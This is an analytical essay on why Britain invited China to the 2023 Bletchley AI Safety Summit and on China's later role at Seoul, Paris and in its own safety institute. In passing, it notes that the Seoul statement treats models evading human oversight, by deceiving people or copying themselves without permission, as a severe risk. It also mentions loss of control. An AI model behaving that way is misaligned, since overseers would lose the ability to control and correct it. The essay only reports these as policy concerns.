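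Cuéllar wrote in his article that China had signed the commitment to test models before release. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin described that agreement as one between American technology companies and a "western subset" of the governments present. Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit. The mistake does not affect what Cuéllar wrote about his own staff, which he was well placed to know, but it is a reason to check his more general claims about what the summit achieved.

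### The reasons ministers gave

The people who made or defended the decision gave these reasons for it:

| Speaker | When | Reason for including China |
|---|---|---|
| Cleverly | 19 September 2023 | Britain cannot protect its public from AI while excluding a leading AI nation |
| Dowden | Later that week | Multilateral diplomacy is not meaningful without China |
| Cleverly | Later that week | China will be active in AI anyway, and the response has to be global |
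| Sunak | 26 October 2023 | A serious strategy must at least try to engage every leading AI power |
| Viscount Camrose | Autumn 2023 | Separate Chinese and foreign methods of ensuring safety would be unsafe |
| Clifford | 2024 | International talks would not be credible without inviting China |

Most of these reasons, like the analysts' claim that governance fails without China, depend on China's size and technical strength. None of the speakers said that Britain should invite China because Chinese scientists or officials were worried about AI.

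Camrose, the minister for AI, came nearest to the analysts' argument. He defended the invitation after Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Sunak to reconsider it. He told a London newspaper that everyone had to be brought "into the same shared risks" and that he thought this was possible (City A.M.'s *UK minister*). But he was describing a common view that the summit might create, whereas the analysts had argued that part of it already existed.

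Sunak's case is the most telling because he had the analysts' evidence at hand but did not use it to justify inviting China. In his Royal Society speech, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he warned that in the most extreme cases people could "lose control of AI completely". He also quoted the extinction statement in full, attributing it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". A few minutes later, he acknowledged that some people would have left China out, and defended the invitation on the ground that China was a leading AI power. He did not mention that Chinese professors had signed the statement he had quoted.

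Sunak may have had a political reason for not mentioning Chinese concern about AI safety. Members of his own party were attacking him because they thought he was soft on Beijing, so calling China powerful was safer than vouching for its good intentions. His silence therefore doesn't prove that Chinese concern played no part in the private discussions.

The wording of the reasons is stronger evidence against the analysis having mattered. Sunak spoke of "at least trying" to engage, and Clifford of "at least" inviting. On this reasoning, Britain had to make the offer whether or not China accepted. If Beijing had declined, the hosts could still have said they had tried, and the summit would have kept much of its credibility. A government that thinks this way does not first need to establish that Chinese experts are worried or that Chinese officials are willing to talk. Those were the two claims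 on which the analysts could tell it something a newspaper reader might not know.

Clifford's surprise in Beijing also suggests that the analysis did not drive the invitation. If the summit team had read and believed the GovAI post's remarks on Chinese interest, or the ambassador's July speech at the UN, they should have expected Beijing to be at least somewhat receptive. They could have read this material and remained doubtful, reasonably, given such thin evidence. But in that case the analysis had not persuaded them, and they invited China anyway.

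Carnegie Endowment authors gave a fuller explanation a year later. They wrote that Britain saw a need to involve China in dealing with potentially catastrophic harms, and was well placed to act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. The ministers may well have thought this, but none of the statements in the table mentions a bridge, and by 2024 the authors knew that the United States and China had both signed the declaration.

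### Other explanations for the invitation

Britain already had a policy of engaging China before the government announced any summit. Cleverly had set out the policy of protecting, aligning and engaging, which Scully recited to Parliament, in a speech at the Mansion House in April 2023. When the UK government announced Cleverly's trip to Beijing, it explained that problems such as climate change "cannot be tackled without China". Three weeks later, he made the same argument about AI to defend the summit invitation. In Beijing he also repeated that "the only way to influence China is to engage with China", as The National reported. This is a general version of the analysts' claim that including China early would shape its policy. Cleverly had evidently held this view for some time, so the similarity is not evidence that he got it from them.

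The policy explains why the Foreign Office was comfortable with the invitation better than it explains why Britain issued it. The same three principles were in force on 8 June, when Downing Street was reportedly speaking only of like-minded countries, and a minister could have cited the principle of aligning with allies to defend leaving China out.

Sunak's wish for a global summit explains more of the decision to invite China. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, called the summit a "bold and risky political move". It doubted whether Britain could lead on AI when the United States, the EU and China were the key players, and whether a prime minister near the end of his term had the stature to bring them together. A meeting of allies would have been easier to arrange, but it would have repeated the work of the G7, which had already discussed AI at Hiroshima in May and was writing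 its own code of conduct. Inviting China made the summit different from the G7 talks. Chatham House thought Britain was probably also inviting China to join a new global research body on AI, and China's membership would have set that body apart from the existing Western ones.

This ambition closely fits Clifford's word "credible" and would also explain a change of plan over the summer. Anyone organising the first global summit on AI safety would soon have to explain the absence of the second-largest AI power. Many people outside government saw the same difficulty without any research on Chinese opinion. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2023) wrote in September that whether to invite China was the biggest decision facing British officials, and that the trade-off was "obvious".

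The advice may also have come from the AI companies, which had better access to Sunak than any think tank is known to have had. He met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together in May, and the June announcement included approving quotes from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to Clarke (2025), in *Matt Clifford*, Clifford had arranged for Sunak to meet Sam Altman of OpenAI shortly before Sunak became prime minister. People also moved between the companies and the government. *On the UK Summit* quotes Hogarth on hiring Jade Leung from OpenAI's governance team for the taskforce.

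There is no public record of what any of these companies told Sunak about China. Hassabis spoke in June of international cooperation "for the benefit of everyone", and Amodei praised the prime minister for "bringing the world together". Both phrases would suit a global summit, but neither names a country. The clearest statement from a technology executive came from Elon Musk, who called Chinese involvement "essential" in his public conversation with Sunak at the end of the summit. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* described Sunak as seeking Musk's approval for the decision. Musk's answer helped Sunak defend the invitation, but it can't have caused it, because the Chinese delegation had already attended.

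Britain may also have needed American consent to invite China. Martin called the invitation "a very big call" by the prime minister and assumed that Sunak had obtained that consent. This was a guess, but a reasonable one, since Sunak wanted Washington at the summit and had promised Biden a coordinated approach. If the Americans could have stopped the invitation, their view mattered more than any think tank's.

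Sunak's ambition and the existing China policy seem enough to have led to the invitation without the analysts. The case for the analysts' influence depends on the apparent change of plan between June and September, when the GovAI post was circulating and someone in government may have needed persuading. A dated briefing on China from GovAI or Carnegie to Black, Clifford or their staff would greatly strengthen that case. For now, the calls from MPs, Vallance and others explain the change at least as well. Kearns spoke to Cleverly while he was travelling to Beijing, though she did not report discussing the summit with him.

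The analysts could have affected the form of the invitation more easily than the decision to send it. Someone had to tell the summit team which Chinese academics and companies were worth inviting, and few people in London outside this small research community would have known. Clifford did not say who advised him, but he said the organisers planned two layers, a global one they expected to be "thin" and a thicker one among Western countries. This resembles the side meetings in the GovAI post, but any experienced diplomat might have thought of it.

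### The guest list and the agenda

The influence of research on AI risk is clearer in what the summit discussed than in who came. The extinction statement appears in the June announcement, Dowden's September speech to the United Nations, and Sunak's October speech. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that in mid-October Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" in the summit's joint text. Garfinkel and Heim had proposed a shared statement on extreme risks as a baseline goal, and a series of further summits. Britain obtained a declaration, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next two meetings. Britain also announced an AI Safety Institute and won support for an expert panel under Yoshua Bengio, both of which resemble items on Carnegie's list.

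These resemblances alone don't prove influence, but Carnegie's documented work with the organisers makes it more likely. Very little of that work concerned China. It mainly covered what advanced AI might do and how governments could test it, and most of the researchers' advice would have been the same for a G7 meeting without China.

The agenda may still have helped to bring China in. Bradford described the alternative to a summit with China as a gathering of countries that wanted to safeguard liberal democracy, and Beijing would have had no place there. In its first announcement, the government had instead chosen to discuss dangers from frontier systems that could affect everyone, which made it awkward to leave out a country that was building them. Ellwood concluded within a day that China should not be left out. If the scientists who warned of extinction persuaded Sunak to take up that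 subject, they contributed indirectly to China's invitation, and would have done so even if no Chinese professor had signed the warning.

They had only partial success with the agenda. Martin found that existential risk dominated some of the discussions at Bletchley, but far from all. Meta's representatives argued strongly for a more optimistic view, and US Vice President Kamala Harris emphasised practical measures against more immediate dangers. Sunak himself told the Royal Society that losing control of AI was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen.

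## What objections did the invitation meet, and how were they answered?

Conservative MPs attacked the idea of inviting China before the government confirmed the invitation, and the attacks continued until the week of the summit. Liz Truss and Bill Drexel, an American analyst, doubted that Beijing would cooperate as the analysts hoped. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that dealing with China made Britain look weak. That could be true no matter how worried Chinese scientists were about AI, so only the doubts about Beijing's behaviour give a reason to reject the engagement-oriented analysis.

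### Would Beijing keep its word?

On 26 October 2023, the day of Sunak's Royal Society speech, Truss published a letter asking him to withdraw the invitation. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes the letter. She wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people, and that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She added that no reasonable person expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law".

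Her description of how Beijing uses AI is close to what some specialists had found, including Sheehan, who had shown that controlling information was a central aim of China's AI rules. But a government that uses AI to control its population can still fear systems that nobody can control, and if anything, its concern with control gives it more reason to fear them.

Truss's case therefore depends on her prediction that China would not keep its promises. This prediction does conflict with the analysts' view that early inclusion would shape China's policy and that shared fear would allow practical cooperation. She supported it with China's general record on international law and gave no example involving AI. The Bletchley Declaration was a political statement with no binding duties, so Britain stood to lose little if China ignored it. Her objection would be stronger against a deal in which Britain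 gave something up in return for Chinese promises.

Ministers replied after the summit by pointing to China's signature. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the Commons on 9 November that people had said China would not come, would not sign and would not agree to keep collaborating, and that it had done all three. Sunak had told reporters much the same a week earlier. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), the official record of the debate, shows that none of the MPs who questioned Donelan challenged the invitation. Her argument was a fair reply to anyone who had expected China to refuse, but Truss had complained that China would not honour what it signed, and nobody could have known after eight days whether it would.

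Truss also cited the 2020 decision by Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. She thought the government should have been as cautious about the guest list. The two cases differ in what China would gain, because a supplier's equipment stays inside a network for years and a delegate leaves after the conference.

Viscount Camrose (Jonathan Berry), the AI minister, made a similar distinction in remarks to City A.M. after her letter appeared. He said the summit was about safety and "absolutely not" about advancing the technology, which Britain would not want to share "with anybody but our allies".

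Camrose's distinction works for Bletchley, where delegates discussed risks in general terms. It is harder to maintain for technical work, such as the shared safety tests that some supporters of engagement hoped would follow. Someone testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon has to find out what the model can do and how to make it do so, and a rival government would like to know both. Some methods that make a model safer also make it more reliable, and so more useful.

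### Drexel, Trager and the nuclear comparison

Drexel worked at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank specialising in military affairs. He gave his view to Time magazine the day after the summit ended (Henshall, 2023, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). He said American diplomats try to keep matters of common concern, such as climate, space debris and biological risks, separate from the rest of the relationship, but they perceived that China "chronically subordinates" such matters to its wider manoeuvring against the United States. He expected even narrow cooperation on AI to be difficult for the same reason.

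He also partly blamed Washington. He said the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI and had tightened its chip restrictions only two weeks before the summit. The British critics did not raise this point, and it makes his objection harder to dismiss as hostility to Beijing.

Drexel was unsure how to interpret the October paper on extreme risks that Andrew Yao and other Chinese academics had co-written. Chinese authorities don't usually welcome petitions, so he suspected the academics had cleared it with officials first. Official approval might mean that the government shared their worries, or that joining the discussion suited Beijing in other ways, at least by gaining time to develop its own AI.

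Drexel did not explain how talks would gain China time, but they might persuade the United States to slow its own companies or delay further export controls. The Bletchley Declaration did neither, so the summit can't have gained China much time. Drexel also raised the possibility that if China's leaders decided the controls made it impossible to keep up, they might push for strict international safety rules to hold back American development. Beijing would then support some of the measures the analysts wanted without sharing their fear.

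His argument is compatible with the analysts' best-supported claim, that Chinese experts are worried. He doubted that their worry reveals the government's motives, or that it would last through a dispute over another issue. His evidence was secondhand and came from one side, as he acknowledged by calling it a perception "on the American side, at least", and Chinese diplomats could well say the same of Washington.

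Robert Trager gave Time the opposing view. He co-directed the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and led work on international governance at GovAI, so he belonged to the same small research community as Garfinkel and Heim. Trager argued that rivals can cooperate on a common interest without improving their overall relations. His example was the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported at a time when, he said, nobody would have called their relations good.

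The treaty shows that bitter rivals can make lasting agreements, but Drexel had not denied that. His claim was about China in particular, and Soviet conduct in the 1960s is weak evidence about China. China's own history with the treaty could support either man, since China stayed out for 24 years and then joined in 1992.

The nuclear bargain was also easier for the superpowers than an agreement on AI would be. Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals, and any other country that joined had to give up the option of acquiring one. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to negotiate about disarmament, but the main restrictions fell on other countries. The closest equivalent in AI would be for Washington and Beijing to keep dangerous models out of the hands of terrorists and smaller states. Their rivalry would not be a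 great obstacle, because both would benefit and neither would have to slow down.

Loss of control is a different problem, since each government would have to restrain its own leading developers without being sure that the other was doing the same. The American–Soviet agreements of 1972, which limited each country's own missiles, are a better comparison. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, but a trained AI model is hard to track because it is a file that anyone with access can copy. The data centres that train the largest models are much easier to find.

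Inspection had already come up in the House of Lords on 26 June (Hansard, 2023). Lord Harries, a former bishop, asked whether the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear material, could be a model for monitoring AI. He also asked about China, and Camrose answered only that part of his question.

Trager's example shows that rivals can cooperate, but it is weak evidence that they were likely to in this case. He did not claim much more than that. He thought later summits might become a useful forum alongside the G7 and direct talks, and he saw "real reasons to question" Washington's hope that export restrictions would be enough. Given that doubt, the critics also had to show that another policy would work better than talking.

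### Objections that did not depend on China's views of AI

Duncan Smith, whom Beijing had sanctioned, argued against the invitation a week before Cleverly confirmed it. He told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world" and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak", HuffPost UK reported. In October he said that the government's stance "smells of appeasement" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*).

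Another MP set out the argument behind these slogans more fully in the Commons on 11 September. Hansard's *Security Update* (2023) records the MP listing a series of incidents, including an MI5 warning about someone working within Parliament and the conduct of China's consul general in Manchester towards demonstrators. After each one, the MP said, there had been "no consequences". If that was right, an invitation would teach Beijing that it could commit hostile acts without being punished, even if its fear of AI was sincere.

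Dowden had opened the debate by listing measures the government had already taken. Britain had banned Huawei from its 5G networks and TikTok from government devices, stopped installing some Chinese surveillance equipment at sensitive sites, and bought China out of the Sizewell C nuclear power project. He said cutting off engagement entirely was not realistic. Chatham House noted that the invitation might seem to contradict official warnings about China, but that the government's 2023 foreign policy review also left room for cooperation, depending on "the choices China makes".

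Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, gave the more practical reply that excluding China from the discussions would do nothing to slow its development of AI. Duncan Smith, however, was concerned with how the invitation would look to Beijing, and neither side offered evidence of how Beijing had interpreted it.

Not all of Parliament's China hawks agreed with him either. Bob Seely, a Conservative who had pushed for a tougher policy, told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was "broadly good news". He saw a risk that China would find out what everyone was doing and "then do their own thing", but he did not want to shut the country out before the conversation had started.

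The Commons debate took place because news had just emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied spying. According to Hansard, Duncan Smith asked when Foreign Secretary Cleverly had learned of the case, which mattered because Cleverly had been in Beijing less than two weeks earlier. Dowden declined to tell MPs when he or others had known.

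Prosecutors charged the researcher and another man in April 2024, then dropped the case in September 2025 for lack of evidence, according to AP's *UK drops charges against 2 men accused of spying for China* (2025). The allegation that critics relied on in 2023 was therefore never tested in court. Even a conviction would have revealed little about China's interest in AI safety, since governments often negotiate with states that spy on them. It would have been a good reason to limit Chinese delegates' attendance, given what they might see and hear, but not to exclude them.

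Ministers did not say how they had weighed that risk. On the day Cleverly confirmed the invitation, an MP submitted the written question about its effect on national security that Scully later answered. In his full answer, on Parliament's written questions service, Scully restated the general China policy, then repeated Cleverly's statement about protecting the public almost word for word. He did not say whether the department had made any assessment.

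China's presence would also limit what the summit could discuss. Garfinkel and Heim had listed this among the drawbacks of inviting China, and UKTN had reported that Darren Jones admitted military AI would be off the agenda. Bradford saw a similar trade-off, expecting the summit to leave out governments' use of AI for surveillance. This drawback remains even if the analysts read Chinese opinion correctly, because worrying about extreme risks would not have made China keener to discuss its own surveillance.

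The government acknowledged the differences and went ahead with the invitation. Dowden told the Financial Times that the government should not rule out engagement with countries that had "less liberal democratic models". Clifford wrote in a magazine article, quoted by PoliticsHome, that the conversation had to include countries "with whom we have profound differences". Neither reply addresses the loss of subjects from the agenda. But the summit was about frontier AI, and a meeting of allies on the same topic might not have spent long on Chinese surveillance either.

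Press reports also described Japan, the United States and the European Union as resisting the invitation, but little is public about their reasons. All three later signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China, which suggests that any resistance was not very firm or that Britain had done something to address it.

Camrose told the Lords that China ranked second in the world in AI, and that the government "would not therefore envisage excluding China" from discussions of frontier risks. But it would work with its partners "to assess the best way forward", so consulting allies was part of the plan from early on. He spoke two weeks before the GovAI post appeared, which means at least one minister was already leaning towards including China, because of its technical strength, before the analysts had published their fullest case. The main open question over the summer may have been whether the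 allies would accept China's inclusion, and on what terms, rather than whether to invite it.

### The second day

The terms Britain settled on kept China out of part of the summit. The Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, cited a September report in the Guardian that Sunak was considering barring Chinese officials from half of the event because of concerns about spying. By late October, the plan was for China to attend the first day but not the second, which would be for like-minded countries. Sunak would lead a small meeting of governments, companies and experts that day while Donelan ran sessions for ministers. Dowden explained on the first day that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join", according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023).

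China's science ministry said afterwards that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, but he was missing from the group photograph and from Britain's list of participants. The British government would not comment. Wu may have joined one of Donelan's sessions rather than Sunak's, or Britain may have let him in and chosen not to publicise it.

On the second day, some participants also agreed to cooperate on testing the leading companies' models. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists them as ten countries, including the United States and Japan, plus the European Union. China was not among them. Its science ministry declined to tell Reuters why, so it is unclear whether Britain had offered China the chance to join.

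By dividing the summit this way, ministers accepted that some work on AI safety should be for allies only, and revived the "like-minded" group that Downing Street had first had in mind. They did not concede the main point to Truss and Duncan Smith, who both wanted China excluded altogether. The arrangement resembled the side meetings in Garfinkel and Heim's July post.

It also weakened the two researchers' argument that China would more readily adopt a framework it had helped to create. China had a part in the declaration but no acknowledged part in the testing agreement, which the Lowy Institute thought "could have more substance" than the declaration. Chinese state media had already objected to such an arrangement, first in the China Daily editorial and then in the Global Times, where Qin An, a Chinese security specialist, said the "like-minded" countries were following Washington in forming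 a "small circle" of allies.

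## What did China do at Bletchley and afterwards?

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, led the delegation to Bletchley Park. Reuters had reported that foreign ministry officials would join him, along with people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. Wu spoke at the opening session on 1 November 2023, sharing the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had just tightened the chip controls.

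### Wu's speech

According to Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters, Wu said in his speech that China was willing to talk more with all sides about AI safety and to contribute to an international system for governing AI. He added that countries "regardless of their size and scale have equal rights to develop and use AI", and called for AI technologies to be publicly available "on open source terms".

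Bill Drexel, the American analyst who doubted that Beijing would cooperate, told Henshall that China benefits from openly released models, which anyone can download, run and alter. He said some people in the West were turning against open release because they feared misuse. He took Wu's remark about equal rights as an allusion to the American chip controls. If he was right, Wu used a speech on safety partly to defend China's access to the technology.

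On the same day, Zeng Yi, the senior Chinese scientist who had warned the UN Security Council about extinction, chaired a roundtable on unexpected leaps in AI capability. Its summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), accepts that open models help research but warns that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after its release. The British drew up the summary with Zeng, so it may not fully reflect his views. Still, he led the discussion that produced this warning about open models, which his government was promoting at the same event.

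Remarks by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister still active in AI diplomacy, suggest that Beijing's position on open models had not changed by February 2025. At the Paris summit, she argued that open release has risks but helps people find and fix flaws quickly, and that the secrecy of some large companies' models was more worrying (Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*). Yoshua Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models, though he agreed that openness made problems easier to spot.

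Chinese state media emphasized different points for readers at home. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the delegation had promoted Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, asked for a larger voice for developing countries, and urged equal weight for development and security. It did not mention the declaration that China joined that day, or the possibility of catastrophic harm.

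### What the declaration commits a signatory to

In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments represented accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and that each would develop its own policies in response, including tools for testing models and more public-sector research. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, to keep talking, and to meet again in 2024.

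Each government can decide for itself what most of these promises mean. Countries would collaborate "as appropriate", and their approaches could differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The governments assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of powerful systems, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. They set no deadline for any policy, defined no level of danger at which a developer must stop, and appointed nobody to check compliance.

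A government could therefore keep its word by attending the next summit, funding some research and adopting a policy it could describe as risk-based. China already had its algorithm registry and its rules for chatbots. Truss had predicted that China would not abide by what it agreed, but it would be hard to prove that any country had broken this agreement.

Parts of the text also suited Beijing. The governments promised to work through "existing international fora", which include the United Nations, and to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. Chinese diplomats may have asked for this wording, but India, Brazil and Kenya also took part and had their own reasons to want it. China made a more notable concession by agreeing with the United States, in a shared text, that problems of controlling AI could lead to catastrophe.

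### The second day

Britain would not confirm the Chinese science ministry's statement that Wu took part in the second day. Horsfall wrote in a newspaper column, *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat at the table*, that Chinese officials attended both days but were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks. Reuters suggested that protocol may have played a part, since Wu was junior to the leaders present. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded, he did not answer directly but said he had achieved the outcome he wanted.

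It is clearer that China did not join that day's agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies or company divisions alongside the governments. None of the companies was Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent had been due to come with Wu. The governments planned to make sure outsiders tested frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, and to share the results where that was safe. To take part fully, China would have had to let foreign governments learn something about what its models could do.

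Eighteen of the 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration, including India and Brazil, were not part of the testing agreement, so China's absence doesn't prove that it refused to join. The participants wrote about cooperating with governments that had "aligned interests", a phrase that would have been awkward to apply to China, but they also hoped to bring in more countries later.

### Seoul

The next summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers were more specific than the governments at Bletchley had been, naming two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might give terrorists or other non-state groups real help in making chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying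 itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to set the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also planned to share testing data through their AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study and test advanced models.

China is not on the official list of signatories to the Seoul statement, which has 27 countries and the European Union. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person, and China joined the ministers' discussions on safety that day. The UK government did not say why China didn't sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had also joined the declaration at Bletchley, are missing from the Seoul list too, though the EU's signature partly covers Ireland.

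China's absence has several possible explanations. Ministers gave safety institutes a central role, and China did not yet have an institute of its own. They also recognized a duty to promote outside evaluation of dangerous models, which Beijing may not have wanted to accept even in a non-binding text. Or Beijing may have preferred another forum. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that China co-sponsored an American-led resolution on AI at the United Nations in the same year. But that resolution dealt largely with sustainable development and the digital divide, so its content may also have made it easier for China to support.

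One Chinese company, the large language model developer Zhipu AI, did make a promise at Seoul. It was among the 16 companies listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each company agreed to publish a framework for measuring severe risks and to say at what point they would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that point, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This was much stricter than anything governments promised at Bletchley, but it was voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds.

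MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the Seoul pledges just before the Paris summit in February 2025. By then China also had its own set of safety commitments, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Seventeen Chinese companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The industry alliance that issued them takes guidance from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Chinese companies could therefore adopt some of the ideas from Seoul without signing a document that two foreign governments had organised.

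In September 2024 China declined to sign another text at a different Seoul summit, this one on military AI. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) has a headline that overstates the text, which was a non-binding declaration that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. As Siddiqui and colleagues note, China reached an understanding with the United States on the same point, so its refusal to sign a multilateral text was not a reliable guide to its view of the content.

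### Paris and after

China signed the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025. Both the French text (Élysée, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive*, 2025) and the English text (Élysée, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025) list it as a signatory. The two lists differ slightly (Cambodia is only on the French one), but neither includes the United States or Britain.

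| Text | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | No |

The Paris statement required less of China than the Seoul one. Most of it concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use and the gap between rich and poor countries. In a short paragraph, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and promised to continue work on transparency and risks to information integrity. The statement omits the severe-risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose in time for Paris. The signatories also favoured open models and supported a global dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations, both of which Beijing had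 wanted. China's signature in Paris is therefore weak evidence that it had moved closer to the Seoul position.

India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026. China took a larger step outside the series that July, when representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, according to DW. The members included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Of these six, only Brazil had joined the Bletchley declaration.

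### China's safety institute

At the Paris summit, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer and colleagues based their account of it on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

They found no sign that China planned such a body until June 2024, when several Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea in response to comments from Max Tegmark. The next month, Communist Party leaders set a goal of establishing a system to supervise AI safety, listing it alongside pandemics and cybersecurity. However, the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and international norms rather than loss of control. Over the following months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete to become the national institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide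 at the United Nations that named a Chinese research network of this kind, which officially launched five months later.

The resulting coalition favoured none of the rivals. It links universities, such as Tsinghua, with state-backed research centres and groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who both signed the October 2023 paper on extreme risks, and Fu Ying has promoted it abroad. In its launch document, the coalition called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. This resembles the work on thresholds in the Seoul statement, though the document also made the United Nations the central place for consultation.

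As of June 2025, CnAISDA could speak for Chinese experts at international meetings and advise the government. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although several of its members did, and it showed few signs of taking on domestic duties. Its website was only in English, and its English name put "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese. Its address was at Tsinghua, and Fu said it had government support, but its exact relationship with the state was unclear.

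Foreign governments also have trouble working with it. The United States has put one of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist, and American officials worry that technical cooperation could improve China's military or other sensitive capabilities. Singapore had fewer difficulties and worked with the academy on testing AI systems for weaknesses.

Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA's international origins to Bletchley. They argue that prominent Chinese figures, by attending the summit and signing the extinction statement, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though it still ranked below economic growth. Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes at the summit, which gave a small group of well-connected Chinese experts foreign institutes to match.

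The sequence fits this account but doesn't show how much the invitation mattered. Chinese specialists followed Western safety work closely and would have learned about the new institutes without going to Bletchley. Their attendance would have mattered more if it raised their standing with officials in Beijing, as Singer and colleagues suggest, but few outsiders could observe that effect. The experts who built CnAISDA also had reason to tell interviewers that it resulted from their long campaign. Singer and colleagues themselves think the government backed it mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions.

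### Tests for extreme risks

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre and one of the CnAISDA members that test models, has done the most detailed published work. In July 2025 it issued a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, and a set of results, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Under the framework, a model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and more controlled release, and one that crosses a red line should not be developed or deployed further.

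The researchers examined seven areas of risk. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research, in which a system improves AI without adequate human oversight. For biological and chemical weapons, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, because many had a good deal of knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses and weak safeguards against giving it out.

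In February 2026, the laboratory published an updated edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It added 17 harder scenarios to a test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, and tried a method in which AI systems attack and defend software to repair its flaws automatically.

This goes well beyond what Concordia found in 2023, when Chinese researchers were not building safety tests for dangerous capabilities. But the laboratory is not a regulator, so its red line is a recommendation, and a Chinese company whose model crossed it would face no legal penalty under the framework. In this case, Concordia also helped create some of the Chinese safety work it reports on.

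### What each step cost Beijing

A government with no fear of AI might still sign a general statement, since signing requires little of it and avoids looking uncooperative. It is less likely to spend money on safety or restrict its own companies without some other reason. The table starts with the acts that required the least of Beijing. This order is a judgement, because China has not published what most of them required.

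| Act | Cost to Beijing |
|---|---|
| Joining the Bletchley and Paris statements | Almost nothing, since neither required a change of policy |
| Attending Bletchley and Seoul | Officials' time, and some risk of embarrassment over limited access |
| Allowing companies to make safety pledges | Little for the state; companies accept voluntary limits |
| Supporting CnAISDA | Political backing, but no separate budget by June 2025 |
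| Testing at the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Staff, computing power and the publication of unwelcome results |
| Founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | Diplomatic effort and probably money, in return for influence |
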